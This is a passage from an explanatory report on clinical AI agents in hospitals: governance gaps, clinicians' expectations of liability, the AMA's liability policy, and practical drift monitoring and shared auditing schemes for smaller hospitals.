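Governance committees have the same gap in their checks. In larger hospitals, a committee or task force often evaluates AI alongside department heads and IT staff. But most governance frameworks at academic medical centres were designed for AI that gives advice, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*. They cover how to validate an output and where to show it to the clinician. An agent that messages a patient or changes a medication list also needs other checks, such as whether it acted on the right patient's record and whether staff can undo the change.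 Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* reports that relatively few organisations have a developed governance plan, though most use AI in some form. The AMA's toolkit makes oversight and monitoring one of its eight steps.

### Who expects to carry the blame

People who build and use these systems say that agents get very little freedom in practice. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the US between August and December 2025. Nearly all said that humans oversee the systems they know, and one called current systems "0% autonomous". Another described an assistant that helps clinicians program deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses electrodes implanted in the brain. It cuts the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, but the clinician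 still reviews the settings before they take effect.

Retina software has given patients results without a doctor's approval since 2018, so Aránguiz Dias and colleagues go too far in concluding that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care. Their interviewees were probably thinking of newer agents built on language models, and the last interviews were held before Utah announced its renewal pilot. One interviewee also called prior authorization a safe place to start because it does not generally affect patient safety. That may be true of an agent that fills in a hospital's request forms, but not of an insurer's software that helps refuse those requests.

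Two accounts of testing fit the weak governance that hospitals report. The head of one start-up said a small group of dedicated physicians tests each change before release. A hospital's chief data scientist said the field does not yet know which measures matter. When he repeatedly asked a system of several agents which clinical trials a certain patient could join, it sometimes found four and sometimes none. Any hospital can repeat a question with little effort, and a system that gives such different answers about the same patient is not ready to act alone.

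Clinicians expect to be blamed. One professor told the researchers that surgeons may distrust a tool because they are "on the hook" for the result. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe how everyone can blame someone else. Developers say their product is only a tool, and hospitals cite the vendor's promises. The clinician may be liable for following the tool's bad advice or for ignoring its good advice.

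German clinicians expect much the same. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses between November 2025 and February 2026. They hoped agents would reduce routine paperwork, but expected to spend more effort monitoring agents, verifying their work and handling exceptions. The paper summarizes one theme as "delegating action without delegating responsibility". The participants were volunteers, and were largely predicting the effects of agents rather than describing experience with them.

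Vendors and hospitals have less reason to pay for audits that would find errors if clinicians bear most of the liability for them. On 9 November 2026, AMA delegates adopted a policy that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA will also seek laws that protect doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation.

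The word "defective" may not cover many of the errors AI tools make. Retina software with a sensitivity of 87 percent misses 13 of every 100 people with the disease even when it works as its maker promised. A vendor could argue that such a miss is not a defect, and the patient would then try to hold the clinic or the doctor responsible. The policy is also only a position the AMA will argue for, and doctors have an obvious interest in it.

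### Whether small hospitals can audit

Price argues that local testing requires expertise, infrastructure and staff that many smaller or underfunded hospitals lack. These hospitals then rely on their clinicians instead. The survey figures support his point about the gap between hospitals, but they do not measure how well any hospital tests.

A small hospital can do some monitoring. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose fixed triggers, including one based on the population stability index, which measures how much the mix of patients has changed since the software was tested. For each group of patients, the hospital subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results for all groups. If patients over 75 rise from 30 to 50 percent of the total, the index is 0.20 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.30) − 0.20 × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.70),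 or about 0.17. Al-Horani and Tadesse would investigate above 0.1 and retrain the model above 0.2, though they tell hospitals to adjust these limits to their own patients and tolerance for risk.

A computer can calculate the index every night without a doctor. The index is only a warning, because software can start making mistakes even when its patients stay the same, and it can still work well when they are older. Their other triggers include a 5 percent fall in how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, which a hospital can measure only if it knows who was really sick. They also recommend retraining every six to 12 months on at least 5,000 patient encounters. A rural hospital that uses a model only for inpatients and admits 1,000 people a year would need five years to collect that many.

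Price would rely less on hospitals and their clinicians. He wants the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI to test how systems perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to spot-check random samples once a product is in use. This would spare small hospitals a job they cannot do well. But the software in his own pneumonia example failed only when it moved to new hospitals, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on central testing. The outside experts would need cases from each hospital, including the small ones.

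Hospitals could share the work. Suppose 20 of them use the same software, and each sends 50 random cases to an outside team that does not see the software's answers. At 15 minutes per case, the team needs 250 hours, or 12.5 per hospital. If it finds no errors in the 1,000 cases, the average error rate across the hospitals is probably below 0.3 percent.

The result for any one hospital is much weaker, because fifty cases without an error cannot rule out a local error rate of nearly 6 percent. If the software failed in 10 percent of cases at one hospital, the team would almost certainly notice, but if it failed in 2 percent, the team would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no error there. It would be sensible for the team to read more cases from any hospital whose patients or equipment differ sharply from the rest.

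To keep the audit independent of the software's supplier, hospitals could fund the team through fees proportional to their income. Wealthy hospitals would pay most of the cost, but they would also benefit, because a fault that reviewers find in a rural hospital's cases may also be present in their own.
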